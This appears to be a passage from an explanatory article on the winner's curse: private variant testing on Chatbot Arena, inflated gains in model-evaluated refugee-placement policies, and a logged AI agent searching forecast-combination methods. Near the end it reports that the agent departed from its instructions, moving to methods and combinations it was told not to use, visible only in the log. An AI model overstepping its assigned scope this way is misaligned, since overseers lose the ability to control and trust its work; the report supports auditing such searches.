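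The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work the reader cares about, and that the set of entries is fixed. The proof also assumes that entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Even if these assumptions hold, the correction accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, not for variation between runs of the same model, test questions that leaked into training data, or variants that developers tried and never published.

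### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

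Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect of luck, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Two identical models should then differ by 12 points on average, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high.

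Real variants differ, so choosing the highest scorer can also select a better model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures conflict. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The simulated variants differed in ability, so part of the gain is real.

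The site's operators disputed several of the findings. They said they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, since the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the private scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that all companies may test several variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. The operators also promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants at once, they would mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

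New votes reduce the inflation in the winner's score, more slowly if the score still includes many old votes. If a variant won on 2,000 private votes and the score combines these with 2,000 new ones, half of the inflation remains, or about 11 of the 22 points. After 18,000 new votes, about 2 points remain. A score based on new votes alone would have no inflation from the private tests.

A company that tests more variants keeps its real advantage even after luck stops inflating its score. That is no problem for someone choosing a model if Arena votes reflect what they need, but votes are a proxy. Private testing also gives companies more data about what Arena users like. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

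### Reported gains from data-driven policies

The winner's curse is harder to see when each person in a study has a separate winner. Suppose a resettlement agency wants to send refugees where they are most likely to find work. Researchers fit a model to past placements, predict each refugee's chance of employment in every city, and choose the placements with the highest predicted total, subject to each city's capacity. They then report the model's predictions for those placements as the policy's expected result. Choosing this way favours cities where the model's prediction is too high, so the average predicted chance of employment is too high, as the average was for the hospital choosing treatments for a hundred patient groups.

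Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed papers that the journal *Management Science* published from 2015 to 2024. They found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to choose a policy and reported the policy's benefit. Of these, 53 relied on a model to predict what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Relying on a model in this way could have exaggerated the 53 results, though they are not necessarily wrong.

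Inverse probability weighting is an alternative that needs no predictions if the past placements were random. It uses only the people who were placed where the policy would have sent them. If a city took 2% of refugees at random, about one in 50 of those the policy would send there went there, so each person who did counts 50 times.

The result is unbiased but noisy. With 1,000 refugees and 43 equally large cities, only about 23 refugees would have a matching placement, so at an employment rate of 34% the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues argue that many studies likewise have enough data to fit a convincing model but too little to check its predictions.

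### Why the usual justifications fail

Many of the 53 papers gave no justification for the method. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted outcomes accurately. Others cited stable results or well-calibrated predictions. Bastani and colleagues consider three further defences: that past treatments were assigned at random, that the type of model is flexible enough to include the truth, and that researchers used separate data to choose and to evaluate the policy. A model can be accurate on past data and still be badly wrong about treatments that few people received, so even all these defences together may not be sufficient.

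Their first example has no noise. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. Past doses were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A straight line through the origin explains 96% of the variation in benefit, but it predicts that the best dose is 1, with a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit there is 0. More data would not help, and a second model fitted to separate data would make the same mistake.

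A more flexible model avoids this error but usually needs regularisation, which keeps its estimates small or simple so that it does not fit noise. Regularisation can also create a false gain. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B and very few to city A, and a refugee's outcome in either city is bx, where x is a characteristic such as language skill. The model has one term for the effect of x in both cities and another for its extra effect in B. Because almost everyone was in B, the two terms are hard to tell apart in the data, and a standard form of regularisation splits the effect equally between them.

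The fitted model then correctly predicts bx in city B but predicts only bx/2 in city A. For a refugee with a negative x, city A looks better, although the true expected outcome is the same in both cities. If x has a standard normal distribution, sending these refugees to A gives a predicted gain of 0.20b, averaged over all refugees, and a true gain of zero. Fitting the model again on new data gives nearly the same split, so the false gain looks stable.

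Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement with 43 cities and 33,000 past refugees. Each person's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a city effect, so reassigning people among the same places could not change the expected employment rate. Gradient-boosted trees, which an influential 2018 study of refugee matching had used, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, but the ranking of the three changed under other simulation settings. Evaluating the policy with models fitted to resampled data did not reliably remove the false gains.

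### What happened in the real refugee study

The team behind the 2018 study saw this criticism before it was published and re-evaluated the study's results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used the original placements and a second set based on data for all of 2016. About 34% of refugees in each set had found work. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

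| Method | Original placements | 2016 data |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Combined method | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Combined method, local weights | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The combined methods start with the model's predictions and correct them using its errors for refugees whose real placement matched the policy. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models underestimate the differences between cities, which would offset the curse.

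The new estimates make it unlikely that none of the gain was real, but most of the intervals are wide and several include zero, so the true gain could be much smaller than the original estimate. The two studies are compatible, because a method that can estimate a large gain when there is none can still be roughly right in a particular case. A reader can't tell which has happened from the model's accuracy. The useful evidence is an evaluation that does not rely on the model, or a simulation of the same procedure with no true effect.

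### An automated search with a complete record

AI agents make it easy to try hundreds of statistical methods, which makes an unexplained best result harder to trust. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tests a way to keep such searches open to inspection. The agent can edit only one program. A fixed second program scores each version, and a log records every attempt, including the failures. The researcher then scores the final version once on data the agent never had.

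The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total to minimise the forecast error on data from late 2000 to 2016. Shin then added data for 2017 to 2025. The table shows how much lower the error was than that of a simple average of the forecasts.

| Search | Experiments | Reduction on search data | Reduction on later data |
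|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 228 | 49% | 19% |
| 3 | 201 | 19% | −9% |

All three searches looked successful on the data they used, but the third produced a method that did worse than the simple average on later data. The later data cover only 36 quarters, and neither of the other two improvements is statistically significant. Changes in the economy may also explain some of the decline in performance. The language model's training data may have included information about the later period, which would make the decline look smaller than it should.

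The log also showed that the agent had departed from its instructions, which could not be seen from the scores. The agent was told to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but as progress slowed, it moved on to different methods and combinations. A reader who saw only the final program would not know how far the search had gone beyond its original question.

### Questions to ask about a reported winner

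| Question | What to look for | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many candidates did anyone try? | Discarded variants, private tests and earlier rounds | Work out how many tries luck would need |
| How noisy was each score? | Standard errors, number of test items, repeated runs | For a percentage p on N items, use √(p(1 − p)/N) |
| How related were the scores? | Shared test items, a shared baseline, edits of earlier candidates | Repeat the calculation with independent and with correlated errors |
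| Who decided when to stop? | A budget fixed before the search | Allow for a search that ended because the score looked good |
| Did fresh data produce the reported figure? | A test that played no part in any choice | Expect the true value to be lower |

Suppose a company announces that a new prompt raised accuracy from 76% to 82% on a test of 200 questions, without saying how many prompts it tried. If a typical new prompt and the old one disagree on 20% of the questions, the noise in the gain has a standard deviation of √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of about 24 prompts that are no better than the old one would have an even chance of gaining 6 points or more. But gains over a shared baseline typically have a correlation of about 0.5, which raises the number of prompts needed for an even chance to about 170. Trying that many would be a lot of work for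 a person but not for an automated search.

If the company kept trying prompts until one gained 6 points, the announced gain is even weaker evidence of improvement, because a long enough search would reach it with useless prompts. Comparing the old and new prompts once on 800 fresh questions would be much more informative. The standard error would be about 1.6 points, small enough to distinguish a real gain of 6 points from none.
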